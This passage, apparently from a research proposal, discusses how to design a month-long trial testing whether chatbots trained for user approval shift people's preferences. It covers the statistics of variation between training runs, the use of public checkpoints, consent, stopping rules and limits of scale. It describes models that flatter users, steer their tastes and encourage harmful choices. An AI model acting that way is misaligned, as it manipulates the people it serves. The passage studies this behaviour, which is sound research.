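People would also stop using the small models sooner. They abandoned the weakest models more often even in the short persuasion conversations, and a month gives them more time to lose interest. The researchers would have to follow up the people who stop talking to their chatbot. Otherwise, the 1-billion-parameter groups would end up consisting mostly of people who liked the model.

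### Why more people cannot replace more runs

Comparing two ways of building an AI system with one training run for each is like comparing two ways of teaching arithmetic with one teacher for each. Testing another thousand pupils would measure those two teachers more precisely, but it would not show how the methods work with other teachers.

If τ is the standard deviation between runs in their average effect on people, the variance of the estimated effect of architecture is roughly

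2τ²/R + 4σ²/N,

where R is the number of pretraining runs per architecture and N the total number of people. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. With one run per architecture, the first term stays at 2τ² however large the trial, and the experiment has no way to estimate τ.

Nobody knows τ for an outcome like this one. Suppose it is 1 point. With six runs per architecture and 22,300 people, the smallest effect of architecture that the experiment could reliably detect would be about 2.0 points. Doubling the number of people would lower this to 1.9, while doubling the number of pretraining runs to 24 instead would lower it to 1.4.

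The effects of post-training and prompts are easier to study because every base model goes through both versions of each. If one run happens to produce an unusually charming model, it will be charming under both sets of labels, so the charm cancels out of the comparison. Differences in how the runs respond to post-training don't cancel, and Yang and Park's results suggest that these could be large. The experiment would have 12 such paired comparisons for the labels and 24 for the prompts, so it would be better at detecting effects of training and objective than effects of architecture and size. Failing to find an effect of architecture would therefore be weaker evidence that there is none.

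### What public checkpoints already allow

Parts of this need no new pretraining. The 50 runs of *PolyPythias* are public, so researchers could put all of them through both kinds of preference training and measure lead and push in each. That would give a first estimate of how much sycophancy varies between runs of one recipe. It would not give τ for people, because the models are too small to hold much of a conversation. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama-style models that differed only in their seed and had a more useful size of 7 billion parameters, but its makers did not release the checkpoints.

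The two Olmo base models could serve as the large models in the design, with one training run per architecture. They are close in size (6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters), though their training differed in some details. Combining them with two sets of labels and two prompts would give eight conditions. With 2,000 people, a month-long trial could detect a difference of about 2.5 points between the labels or between the prompts for these two models. It could not show whether a difference between the transformer and the hybrid came from the architecture or from chance variation between the two training runs.

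That trial would be the sensible first step. It would cost a small fraction of the full experiment, and if neither labels nor prompts changed what people wanted, there would be less reason to pay for twelve pretraining runs.

### Ethical limits and what stays out of reach

The trial is meant to change what people want, so participants need to agree to that beforehand. Telling them their chatbot's goal might spoil the comparison. Researchers could instead tell everyone that their chatbot may try to influence their habits, then reveal each chatbot's goal at the end. A general warning might not remove the effect, since a warning and clear labels only slightly weakened the persuasion in the book-buying experiment.

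A model trained for approval may encourage harmful choices, as the models of Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. The trial would therefore have to exclude people at particular risk and set rules in advance for stopping a condition. It would also need the same safety filter on replies in all 48 conditions. The filter would probably intervene more often with models trained for approval, making them look less harmful than they are, so the researchers should record every intervention. They should also plan how to withdraw the chatbots, because distress at parting rose most in the last week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

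A less harmful version of the experiment would use preferences that hardly matter. One prompt could reward the model for getting people interested in birdwatching, and the other for getting them interested in sketching. If people became more interested in whichever hobby their prompt rewarded, that would count as capture under the working definition, and no one would be worse off. But an interest in a new hobby may not develop the way a growing taste for validation does, and that is the change that worries people most.

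An experiment of this kind would miss any effect that appears only in models the size of Llama 3.1 405B or larger. Training that model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, some 200 times the compute budget for all twelve runs, and an experiment needs several runs of each kind. Researchers also cannot hold people to one assigned chatbot for years. Even over a month, many participants would also use commercial chatbots, which would make the groups more alike.

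The effect of retraining a model on users it has already changed is harder still to test. Once a group's ratings shape the next version of its chatbot, each person influences what the others see, so the whole group and its model count as a single observation. To learn whether repeated retraining amplifies a taste for flattery, researchers would need many separate groups, each with its own model and several rounds of training. Adding people to each group would not reduce the number of groups required.
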